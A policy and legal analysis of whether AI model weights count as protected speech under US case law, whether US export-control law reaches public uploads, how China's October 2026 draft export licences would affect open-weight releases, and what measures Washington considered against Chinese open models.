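As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper and a short program, and later wrote out the program's steps in English. When he asked the State Department whether he could publish them, it replied that Snuffle was a munition and that all three needed a licence. It dropped its claim over the paper only after he sued.

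In December 1996 President Clinton moved control over civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department. The department's rules treated putting encryption software on the internet as an export unless the publisher took precautions to keep foreigners from getting it. An author could export source code on paper without a licence, but not the same code on a floppy disk.

Bernstein won *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999) in the Ninth Circuit by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that it was regulating only what the code could make a computer do. Fletcher answered that programmers also write source code for people to read, and that its practical function does not remove its First Amendment protection. Judge Nelson dissented, arguing that most people who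 obtain encryption code want to use it and only a few can read it.

The majority kept its ruling narrow. It said that much software is surely not expressive, and it gave no opinion on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs directly. That omission matters because weights look more like object code than source code. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) says the judges declined to protect object code, but a footnote in the opinion expressly leaves the question open.

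On 30 September 1999, the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear Bernstein's case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion in his favor. The larger panel never ruled, so the opinion binds no court, although judges still cite its reasoning.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department let him export a printed textbook chapter but told him an electronic edition would need a licence if it contained controlled code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that the code's practical function affects how far the government may regulate it, and that national security can outweigh free speech.

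The Commerce Department had changed its rules while the appeal was pending, so the Sixth Circuit sent the case back without deciding whether the controls were lawful. *Junger* is still good law, but it covers only source code and does not prevent the government from regulating that code.

### From a licence to a notice

The new rules, issued in January 2000, let people publish encryption source code without a licence if they sent the government a copy or its internet address. They did not have to wait for a reply. The government amended the rules again that October and presented its policy in the Federal Register (2000) as a balance between electronic commerce, law enforcement, national security and privacy.

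The Bureau of Industry and Security later dropped most of the notices too. Since 2021, its *Export Administration Regulations* have required publishers to notify the government only if their source code uses non-standard cryptography.

Replacing the licence with a notice removed most of what the judges had objected to in *Bernstein*, because officials cannot refuse a release when they are only notified of it. But no final court judgment forced the government to make the change, so it is weak evidence that requiring a licence for weights would be unconstitutional.

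### Defense Distributed

The Texas company Defense Distributed publishes files for 3D-printing guns. In 2013 the State Department made it take down the plans for a plastic pistol, saying that posting them could be an unlicensed export of weapons data. The company sued, and in 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend the department's rules during the lawsuit but did not decide whether the files were speech. In 2018 the department settled and agreed to let the company publish, and several states then sued to stop the release.

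New Jersey's attorney general also ordered Defense Distributed to stop publishing files for use by the state's residents. The state then made it a crime to give digital instructions for printing a gun to anyone who is not a licensed gun manufacturer, according to *Is Code Protected Speech?*, a law-journal account of the case. The company challenged the law and lost in the Third Circuit on 12 February 2026 (*Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*).

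The court agreed that the First Amendment covers some code, but excluded "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use" (quoted in Bearing Arms, 2026, a gun-rights site). Defense Distributed lost because its complaint did not explain how people used the files to communicate ideas. The court refused in April to rehear the case (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). The company then asked the Supreme Court to decide when the First Amendment covers computer code (The Firearm Blog, *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*).

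According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the ruling improved technology companies' chances of claiming protection for their code. Everytown Law's gun-control lawyers drew the opposite lesson in *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution*, concluding that many types of code get no protection. Both readings fit the decision. An AI developer that sued in the Third Circuit would have to give facts about how people use weights to communicate, because it would not be enough to argue that weights are code and code is speech.

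### Are weights speech?

In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues that model weights generally are not speech. Programmers write source code partly for each other, he argues, but weights are billions of numbers that instruct a machine, and even an expert cannot read them. He borrows an example from another legal scholar, Orin Kerr. Handing somebody a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that does not make the padlock speech, because every object conveys information about itself and so everything would count as speech.

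Mark and Scher also treat weights as functional, but they think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run a model, because engineers write and discuss them. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also treats the release of weights as conduct. On these views, a government could stop a developer from uploading a model but would have much more trouble blocking a paper about how the model works.

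The lawyer Michel Paradis reverses this division in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). He sees algorithms mainly as instructions, which the government has some freedom to regulate, and a language model's weights as a representation of the speech the model learned from. Developers choose that speech and decide how much each part should count. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about social media, the Supreme Court said that compiling other people's speech can itself be expressive. Paradis concludes that rules on language models should face the strictest constitutional test. He does not extend the argument to models trained on other material, such as protein structures.

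Paradis answers the objection that model weights are unreadable numbers by noting that nobody can read the raw data on a music CD either. The comparison is imperfect because a CD plays the same song each time, while a language model writes something different for each prompt and can contradict itself. His point about editorial choice is stronger, because a developer that trains a model to present a particular political outlook has made a choice that users will notice. But a rule aimed at a model's hacking ability has little to do with that choice.

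Others defend weights as published information that researchers need. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2024) told the NTIA that the First Amendment might limit what the government could do about open models. CDT and Mozilla also led a joint comment, which Rozenshtein quotes, warning that export controls on weights could "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". EFF, the digital-rights group that represented Bernstein, argued in 2026 that controls on AI models raise the same free-speech concerns as the old controls on encryption.

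Researchers do study weights, but they use software rather than reading the numbers themselves, for instance to compare versions saved at different stages of training. Rozenshtein replies that even if weights resemble scientific data, people mainly use them to run the model. That is probably true of most downloads, but people also mainly ran encryption software rather than studying it, and Bernstein won with sworn statements from cryptographers about how they used source code in their work.

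EleutherAI could offer similar evidence for Pythia, a set of models it published for research on how language models learn. A company releasing a coding model for businesses would have a harder case. Under the Third Circuit's approach, whether the First Amendment applies could therefore depend on the publisher's purpose and how people use the file. This would be awkward for a security rule, because the danger a file poses doesn't depend on who publishes it.

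Users may also have First Amendment rights. Rozenshtein accepts that a ban on weights could violate them if it kept people from using models at all, just as a ban on selling a video game would. In 2024 he thought this would rarely matter, because most people use hosted models and do not need the weights. The June 2026 order against Anthropic weakens that argument, because it showed that the government might cut off hosted access too.

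Courts have also barely begun to consider whether a model's answers are speech. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that they are and criticises one of the first judges to consider the question, who was unconvinced. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects text that people produce with a language model, as human speech. A ruling that it does would only indirectly help someone who wants to publish weights, because the government could still argue that it was regulating the tool and not the text.

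### Testing a licence for uploads

Suppose BIS required a licence before an American developer could upload the weights of any model with strong hacking abilities. If weights are not speech, BIS would need little more than authority from Congress and a reasonable justification. If they are, a court would probably ask whether the licence was a prior restraint and whether it passed intermediate scrutiny.

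A prior restraint stops people from publishing something, whereas an ordinary speech law punishes them afterwards. Courts are suspicious of prior restraints because officials can use them to hide abuses of power, and because people who fear a refusal may censor themselves. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court set out three safeguards for licensing systems. Officials must decide within a short, fixed time, a court must be able to review the decision quickly, and the government must go to court and prove its case if it wants to block publication.

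The encryption rules in *Bernstein* failed the first two requirements. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline, and applicants could not ask a court to review a refusal. The majority also objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion. The 2018 export-control act still exempts most decisions from ordinary court review, so a licence requirement for uploads under the existing procedures would be vulnerable if a court treated weights like the source code in *Bernstein*.

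A licensing rule could avoid these problems if the government published the tests a model must pass, decided within 30 days, and went to court whenever it wanted to block a release. Mark and Scher call such licensing an "administrative prior restraint" and expect courts to allow it. They think secrecy orders on AI research would face a much harder test, under which the government would have to show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

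That test comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the government failed to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The government did not claim to meet it in *Bernstein*. It would also be hard to meet for most models, because somebody would have to download the weights, run them and carry out an attack before any harm occurred.

Intermediate scrutiny, which is less demanding, applies when the government restricts speech as a side effect of pursuing another aim. The Supreme Court developed the test in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), which concerned a man who burned his draft card. The government must have an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and must restrict no more speech than it needs to. In *Junger* the judges added that the harm must be real and that the rule must reduce it "in a direct and material way".

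BIS could easily show an important interest in preventing cyberattacks, and tests by CAISI and AISI would help it prove that a particular model was dangerous. It would have more trouble showing that the licence requirement reduced the danger. Refusing an American company a licence might delay attackers by several months if no equally capable model were available, but it would achieve little if a Chinese company had already published one. A licence requirement that was lawful for a model at first could therefore become unlawful once a comparable model was published.

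The rule would also be easier for BIS to defend if it required a licence only for models that had failed a specific hacking test, rather than for every model above a certain size, since most large models have many harmless uses.

A court could also choose strict scrutiny, which Paradis favours. The government would then need a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule, though Paradis notes that it sometimes wins national-security cases even under this test. A court is more likely to apply strict scrutiny if officials object to the information a model gives people, such as instructions for making a weapon, than if they object to its ability to break into computers by itself. The Ninth Circuit did not decide in *Bernstein* which of the two levels of scrutiny applied.

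Even if weights are not speech, officials could not deny a developer a licence as punishment for its opinions. EFF made this argument about the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which EFF considers retaliation for the company's public refusal to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A court temporarily blocked the decision. A developer that had criticised the government could argue the same about a licence refusal, but it would need evidence of the officials' motives.

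### Does the 2018 act give the power?

BIS also needs authority from Congress. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2026) argues that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows controls on commercial AI because the act covers technologies with both civilian and military uses. Weights fit the act better than hosted access does. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls them "the cleanest fit" for export-control authority because they are the technology itself. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (Harvard Law Review) agrees that giving a foreign person access to weights is probably a release of technology.

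These arguments are most convincing for a private transfer, such as sending weights to a laboratory in Beijing. A public upload is different because Americans download the file too. A developer could try to limit downloads to Americans, but it would have to check every user's status, and the model would no longer be open. In practice, a rule about exports would also control publication within the United States. The Ninth Circuit noticed the same effect in *Bernstein*, where the encryption rules limited what Bernstein could say to people in his own country.

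Mark and Scher doubt that existing law lets an agency require licenses for AI releases. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance, so Mark and Scher think Congress would have to pass a new act first. BIS could reply that Congress created export controls so that officials could restrict sensitive technology as it emerged. That argument is stronger for restricting a few models with proven military uses than for a general licensing system.

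The President might use emergency economic powers instead, but Congress limited those in the Berman Amendment, which protects "informational materials" such as books and films. Legion LegalTech argued in its abandoned lawsuit that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials. The export-control act has no equivalent limit, as the Harvard Law Review essay notes, so the government has a good reason to rely on that act.

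The government would still have to choose whether to treat weights as object code or as technology. Comparing them to object code, which machines run and people do not read, would help it defeat a free-speech claim. But the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. If a court accepted the comparison for both purposes, a company could give the weights to a foreign engineer in California without a licence, though it might still need one to send them abroad. BIS avoided this problem in 4E091 by classing weights as technology, but the regulations define technology as information, which makes it easier to argue that weights are speech.

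No court has decided whether weights are speech, whether BIS may remove them from the published exclusion, or whether the 2018 act covers a public upload. It is also unclear who could bring a case. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, asks who outside the AI companies would have the right to sue. A developer that wanted to publish would have the clearest claim, and under the reasoning in *Bernstein* it might not have to apply for a licence first. But a company that depends on the government for contracts or other export licences may prefer to keep its weights private.

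## What would China's proposed export licences do to open releases?

In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed requiring Chinese developers to get an export licence before they first publish the weights of a very large or highly ranked AI model. The United States has never tried such a requirement. The Ministry of Commerce has promised to grant the licences almost automatically, so most open releases would probably continue, but officials would have a procedure in place for delaying or stopping one. The proposal does not cover weights that developers have already published.

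### Announcement 48

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. Officials have revised it many times since 2001. They added AI in August 2020, restricting exports of AI interface technology and of systems that recommend content based on user data, as Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制* describes. By then, the first Trump administration had threatened to ban TikTok unless its American assets were sold, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

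The catalogue has since expanded to include technologies in which China leads. In July 2025 officials added several methods for making lithium-ion batteries. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), a translation by a Georgetown University research centre, interprets this as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in these methods.

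By July 2026 the Ministry of Commerce was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models. World Journal's *中國擬限制海外取得尖端AI模型 防關鍵技術外流*, citing Reuters's anonymous sources, reported that the talks covered closed models and some open-weight ones. Any limits might apply only to future models.

On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48 of 2026, which proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI and the rest in solar power and biomedicine. The proposal would ban exports of 14 of the 40 and require licences for the other 26. Among the AI technologies, it would ban exports of six and require licences for 17, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

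### Registration before export

The prohibitions and licences were a draft, open for comment until 15 November. A separate duty to register exports took effect on the day of the announcement and lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. It applies to exports of all 40 technologies, including those already under way. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, notes that no earlier revision of the catalogue came with interim registration.

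A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad or licenses it for use abroad. It must also register if the technology's owner, or whoever actually controls it, is about to become a foreign party. The ministry can add other situations that require registration. ChinaTalk connects the rule on changes of control with Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but the companies had to reverse the deal after the Chinese government reviewed it.

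None of these situations explicitly mentions open release, but an open licence lets people abroad use the technology, so the rule on licensing probably covers open releases. The registration form also has a question about exports without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing. Developers have to judge for themselves whether they need to register.

Registration is only a filing. Officials do not approve the export at this stage, although a company still needs any permission that older rules require (National Law Review, 2026).

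On 22 October, six days after the announcement, a social-media account belonging to China's state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered under the new rules and had then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. This suggests that registration can be quick. But the account did not identify the releases, and state media had an interest in showing that the rules were harmless.

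### Three tests for large models

The draft would restrict the "core technology" of any large model that meets at least one of these tests:

- The developer trained it with at least 10²⁶ FLOP.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten in a public evaluation at the time of export.

Core technology includes the weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), the source code and the architecture. It also includes methods for training the model better or running it faster.

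News reports disagree about whether the restriction applies only to models trained on sensitive data. According to The Straits Times, it covers models that were trained on "important data" and have either two trillion parameters or a top-ten rank. Important data is a Chinese legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. On this reading, a developer could freely export an enormous model trained only on ordinary web pages.

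Under the draft, a model would have to meet only one of three tests, on compute, size or rank, to be restricted. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, working from the annex to the announcement, reads the tests this way and treats training on important data as a separate ground for restriction. National Law Review and ChinaTalk also read the three tests as alternatives. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is therefore large enough to meet the size test whatever its training data, although Moonshot has already published its weights.

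The rule on important data has two exceptions. It does not apply if the data was lawfully available to the public, or if important data makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of the total and the developer meets further conditions, such as taking security measures and making sure the model does not reproduce the data in its answers. For a model trained on 36 trillion tokens, 0.1 per cent would allow up to 36 billion tokens of important data. Jincheng Tongda & Neal points out that these exceptions do not exempt a model that meets one of the other tests.

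A stricter category, "core data", covers information whose leak could do especially serious harm. Companies could not export models trained on core data, even as open releases.

### Applying the tests to a model

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has, as its name indicates, 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active for each token. Suppose Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, a figure assumed here for the sake of the example. The usual formula gives

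6 × (95 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about a fifth of the compute threshold, but the model would still be covered under the size test, which counts all 2.4 trillion parameters.

The compute test currently adds nothing to the draft's coverage. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's estimates, reports that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached 10²⁶. Four had more than two trillion parameters: K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and the model in the example. Chinese developers are short of chips and often build mixture-of-experts models, so size is a better sign of a leading Chinese model than compute.

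The fixed threshold is also easy to avoid, because a developer could stop at 1.9 trillion parameters. Still, it will cover more models as developers build larger ones. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with five to ten trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times. The Ministry of Commerce has promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, but it has not given a schedule.

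The ranking test is the hardest to predict. Under the draft, rankings can come from major testing organisations or large industrial platforms, in China or abroad, and can cover overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide use, safety, training efficiency or something else. One high rank is enough to meet the test. The draft names no ranking body, as ChinaTalk notes, and rankings often differ.

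A small, cheap model could therefore need a licence because it is popular. Colville, an analyst at the research institute ASPI, reports in the newsletter *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was the most-used model on the marketplace OpenRouter in October. DeepSeek has no model with two trillion parameters, so a similar future model might need a licence only because of its rank.

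The result of the ranking test also depends on when the export takes place. If a developer publishes a model's weights on launch day, the model may have no rank, because nobody has used it yet and few outsiders have tested it. If the developer offers hosted access for a few weeks first, the model has time to reach the top ten. The test could therefore encourage developers to publish weights immediately, even though it would be safer to let outsiders test the model first.

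### Models that are good at hacking

For some models, hacking ability could matter more than size. The draft would prohibit outright exports of AI that generates and alters malicious code. Colville lists high success rates in running such code, getting past cyber defences and escaping from sandboxes, the closed environments where developers test software. The ministry has not promised automatic licences for prohibited technology, so a developer could not publish it.

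It is unclear whether this ban would cover a general-purpose model. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explains that the entries on cyberattacks include conditions about use against sensitive systems, such as critical infrastructure and defence networks. The ban may therefore not cover a coding model that happens to be good at hacking. AI that helps find security flaws would be restricted rather than banned, because defenders need it too, so a developer could still publish it with a licence.

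If officials read the ban broadly and decided that an open-weight model met the ban's conditions, a delay for testing, such as Z.ai's two weeks with GLM-5.3, would not be enough to allow its release.

### Four routes abroad

According to the ministry's answers, reprinted in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), a company exports a restricted model when the technology moves from China to another country. The table applies this to the 2.4-trillion-parameter model, assuming Alibaba has not yet published the weights.

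| What Alibaba does | Who receives the weights abroad | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Sells hosted access from servers in China | Nobody | No export licence |
| Runs the model on its own servers in Singapore | Alibaba itself | Licence, which may be automatic |
| Licenses the weights to a foreign cloud company | One outside company | Ordinary licence |
| Publishes the weights | Anyone | Automatic licence |

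Alibaba would need a licence to serve a customer in Jakarta from a server in Singapore, but not from one in Hangzhou, because it would have to send the weights to Singapore. The customer would get the same answers from either server. The ministry cites a company's own foreign cloud as a case where the risk is "relatively controllable" and an automatic licence may apply. It does not explain how officials would assess the risk in other cases.

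The exemption for hosted access covers only use of the model. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns that a company could still be exporting technology if it sent model files or restricted technical documents to a customer along with the service.

The ministry would also exempt "lightweight" models that run on a user's own device, but it has not defined the term. Colville suggests it may mean compressed models on laptops or on small servers sold with the software installed. A broad definition would let Chinese companies keep supplying small models abroad without a licence, while the largest went through the new procedure.

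Licensing the weights to a foreign cloud company would be the slowest route, because existing Chinese rules require an exporter of restricted technology to get an official letter of intent before serious negotiations and an export licence afterwards. These requirements would matter most for a model that a company wants to sell abroad without publishing its weights. Once the weights are public, a foreign cloud company can download them, although it may still need the developer's permission for commercial use, as large hosts do for K3.

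Alibaba could therefore find it easier to publish its weights than to sell them to one customer. This makes sense if the government wants to encourage open releases, but it is an odd security measure, because any buyer that officials would have refused could download the published model.

### When a model counts as public

The ministries would exempt technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or other means. K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro qualify, so people abroad could keep downloading them, and the Chinese government would not try to recall existing copies.

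A new model's weights, by contrast, are private until the developer publishes them, and publishing them would require a licence. National Law Review therefore advises companies not to treat a first release as "already public". The developer would have to use the automatic licence for the release, and the exclusion would apply only afterwards.

The same reasoning probably covers updates. Suppose Moonshot trained K3 further and produced a better version with the same 2.8 trillion parameters. The new weights would not be public, and the model would still be above the size threshold, so Moonshot would probably need a new licence for each major version. A user abroad who fine-tuned the old, public weights would not be exporting anything from China.

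Publishing a model's weights takes them out of American export control under the published exclusion, but the Chinese exclusion applies only if the technology was already public before the developer acted.

Chinese developers have a reason to publish models before the final rules take effect, because those models will count as already public, while models published later might need a licence. ChinaTalk expects the draft to encourage companies to rush out models that exceed the thresholds. Rushing could leave less time for safety tests, even though the ministry justifies the rule partly on safety grounds.

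### How automatic the licence would be

The ministry has promised automatic licences for open-source releases of restricted AI technology. It calls the procedure *ji bao ji chu*, roughly meaning that a company can export as soon as it reports. *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, in the state newspaper Global Times, says exports would proceed "upon registration". In the original Chinese, the ministry made the slightly weaker promise that the measures would "basically" achieve this.

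China does not yet have a procedure for automatic technology licences. It has used automatic licences for imports of goods since 2004, mainly to monitor trade, and Colville reports that they usually take ten working days. If technology licences took as long, the delay would be small but noticeable. If Moonshot had applied for one when it launched K3 on Thursday 16 July, the ten working days would have ended on 30 July, three days after it published the weights.

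National Law Review notes that the eligibility rules do not exist yet either, so the ministry still has to decide who qualifies. One question is whether "open source" includes licences like K3's, which restricts large hosting businesses. K3 does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, and if Chinese officials applied a similar standard, few of the country's best-known models would qualify. They almost certainly mean something looser, since the policy would otherwise do little for the releases it is meant to encourage.

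The effect on open releases would depend mostly on whether officials could refuse a licence. A Chinese licence that took effect when the developer submitted a form would work much like the notice that replaced American encryption licences in 2000. If officials could ask questions, pause the review or find that a release did not qualify, the developer would in effect need permission.

### DeepInfer

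On 20 October, four days after the announcement, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, a system that helps AI models run faster and more cheaply. It contains no model weights, and Colville uses it to show how far the draft might reach.

The case for requiring a licence rests on the draft's list of core technologies, which includes methods for running a large model faster. DeepInfer supports DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the most-used model on OpenRouter. If officials accept OpenRouter's ranking, V4.1-Flash would count as a top-ten model, and DeepInfer could be part of its core technology. Colville considers this a real possibility because the state news agency Xinhua and the *People's Daily* cite OpenRouter as evidence that Chinese models are popular abroad.

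On the other hand, DeepSeek had already published V4.1-Flash, so the draft did not cover the model itself, and it would be strange to restrict DeepInfer for supporting a model that anyone may download. But the draft lists acceleration methods separately from weights, and DeepInfer was not public before 20 October, so the exclusion for public technology does not clearly exempt it.

DeepSeek may have registered DeepInfer before publishing it. The state broadcaster reported a registration by DeepSeek two days after the release but did not name the product. Even if it was DeepInfer, the company may have registered only as a precaution, because registering was less risky than misreading rules that officials had just written.

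The uncertainty also affects the code that developers and universities regularly publish to make other people's models run better, much of which works with whichever model is popular at the time. If each tool needed a ranking check and a form, some engineers would publish less often or leave China's leading models out of their tests. A graduate student with a useful program may not have lawyers to handle this, as large companies do.

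### Light monitoring or a power to block

Colville thinks the government's priority is to monitor open releases, not to obstruct them. The draft reflects the importance of open-source AI to the leadership's AI strategy. The ministry did not restrict hosted access, and it promised automatic licences for open releases, data centres that Chinese companies run abroad, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards. Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization would get further help with sharing technology.

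ChinaTalk argues that publishing weights cost Chinese companies revenue but won them trust and users around the world and made them serious competitors to American developers. If the Chinese government wants foreign businesses to build on Chinese models, export licences would undermine that goal by making the next release uncertain.

The ministry says the revision is routine and not aimed at any country. *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management*, a commentary in the same state newspaper, Global Times, compares it with export controls in the United States, the European Union, Japan and South Korea. Other countries do control technology, but that does not show that the Chinese controls will be mild.

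There are good reasons to expect more than monitoring. ChinaTalk describes the catalogue as a set of tools for using other countries' dependence on China. In April 2025 China announced export controls on rare earths, and Colville attributes the damage to world supply to the ministry's slowness in issuing licences, which stopped exports without a ban. He adds that the cases differ because rare earths went through the standard licensing procedure and China had never promised to license them automatically.

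The draft may also protect trade secrets. ChinaTalk describes the restrictions on frontier models mainly as a way to protect intellectual property, which President Xi Jinping has linked to national security. The draft covers finished weights, but also the training code and intermediate checkpoints that open-weight developers usually keep private. It might therefore mainly affect company sales, foreign investment and private transfers of know-how, while developers continue to publish finished weights much as before.

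The Chinese government can already intervene without the new list. According to the Mondaq article, Article 20 of the Foreign Trade Law lets the Ministry of Commerce temporarily restrict a technology outside the catalogue if the State Council, China's cabinet, approves. The draft would make intervention easier and less visible. Officials would know about a large release in advance and could hold it up by leaving an application unanswered, without asking the State Council for an emergency measure.

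Colville calls this "regulatory leverage" and thinks officials could later use it to delay, block or redirect the best open releases. Even without a formal refusal, a company would have good reason to wait if an official advised it to, because it also depends on the government for other licences. Outsiders might then see only a postponed launch.

The evidence so far suggests light monitoring, but it is limited mainly to the ministry's promises and one report that two companies had registered successfully. A better test would be the release of a model with over two trillion parameters that is also very good at hacking, because the government's wish to promote Chinese AI would then conflict with its stated concern about misuse.

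Comments on the draft closed on 15 November. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's analysis, published two days later, still described the licences as proposals, but it used documents only up to 17 October, so it is not evidence of how the ministries responded. The final text will matter most where the draft is vague. A deadline after which a licence takes effect automatically, with a short list of reasons for refusal, would make the procedure close to a notification requirement. Without both provisions, developers would have only the ministry's assurance to rely on.

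### How the Chinese and American designs differ

The Biden administration's January 2025 rule and the Chinese draft both use the figure of 10²⁶ operations, but they treat publication in nearly opposite ways.

| | American rule of 2025 | Chinese draft of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Open or closed models that meet the compute, size or ranking test |
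| Material covered | Weights | Weights, checkpoints, source code, designs and methods |
| First open release | No licence | Automatic licence |
| Hosted access | No new restriction | No restriction |
| Private transfer of weights abroad | Licence, with an exception for companies from partner countries | Licence, automatic in some cases |

The difference partly reflects whether each country's leading developers publish their model weights. The leading American developers kept theirs private, so a rule against theft and private transfer could protect their best models without restricting open releases. Most of the leading Chinese developers publish theirs, so a Chinese rule that exempted every publication would have missed many of the models the government most wanted to watch.

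The thresholds also suit different industries. A compute test alone would have covered no Chinese model in October 2026, and a size test would have worked poorly for the American rule, because leading American companies often do not disclose their models' parameter counts. The American rule could adjust to progress automatically as developers published larger models, while the Chinese rule could adjust only when officials decided that a technology had become too ordinary to control.

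The Chinese draft treats hosted access more like the American rule of 2025 than like the June 2026 order against Anthropic. Foreign customers could keep using a restricted model through its developer's interface even if officials refused to let the developer publish the weights. Publishing them anyway would be an illegal export.

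## Can the receiving country close off foreign open models?

A government can make a foreign open-weight model too risky for most large companies to use, but it cannot stop individuals from running copies they already have. In 2026 the Trump administration considered sanctioning Chinese developers of open models, putting them on a trade blacklist, and banning American cloud companies from doing business with them. By late November it had not used any of these measures to punish a company for its open models. It had removed DeepSeek's products from government systems, and officials were still discussing whether to require companies to disclose their use of Chinese models.

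### What Washington considered

The Commerce Department drafted rules in the summer of 2025 to protect American supply chains from Chinese open-source models, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, which draws on reporting by Axios. Advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked the drafts. Supporters of restrictions regained influence in July 2026, after Moonshot AI's launch of Kimi K3 and some White House staff changes. One option was an executive order that would impose security requirements and liability on American companies that host Chinese models.

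That summer the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, spent weeks debating sanctions, a trade blacklist and the cloud ban with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. They set these options aside after technology companies objected, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which cites the New York Times. The administration then concentrated on making American models more competitive. In July the White House had leaned towards banning specific Chinese models instead of all of them, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

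OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly pressed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals, citing national security. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta lobbied against the restrictions, as did a public letter from the industry. Both sides had a financial interest. Cheap Chinese models put pressure on the prices of OpenAI and Anthropic, closed developers that were planning to go public. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models, and Nvidia sells chips to run them.

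In public, OpenAI took a softer line and signed the industry letter. A spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" and called for a national framework, but did not explain how it would work. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies benefit from safety rules that keep competitors out, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*.

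Trade diplomacy was also a reason for restraint. Industry officials expected no hard measures before President Xi Jinping's visit in September, and the two countries later extended their trade truce to January 2027.

| Measure | Status in late November 2026 | Effect on weights already downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Financial sanctions on developers | Threatened | Americans could not pay the developer or sign a licence with it |
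| Trade blacklist | Set aside as a response to open models | None directly, but the developer would have trouble buying American chips |
| Ban on American clouds dealing with developers | Set aside | Clouds could lose models that need the developer's agreement |
| Liability for hosts of Chinese models | Considered, not adopted | Many hosts would drop the models |
| Removal from government systems | Adopted for DeepSeek only | Agencies and their suppliers must stop using them for government work |
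| Public disclosure by companies | Under discussion | Use would stay legal but become public |

### How the measures would affect a copied file

Blocking sanctions would forbid Americans to do business with the developer. Sanctions on Moonshot would greatly affect the hosting of K3, because large American hosting businesses could no longer lawfully make the agreement that Moonshot requires of them. Sanctions on Z.ai would affect GLM-5.2 less, since the MIT licence allows anyone to host it without contacting Z.ai. Courts might still have to decide whether using a sanctioned company's free weights counts as dealing with the company, and whether weights are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from emergency economic sanctions.

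The Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, restricts exports to a company but does not stop Americans from downloading what the company publishes. The department listed Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, in January 2025, and Z.ai later published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. A listing can slow a developer's next model by making chips harder to get, but it does not affect existing weights.

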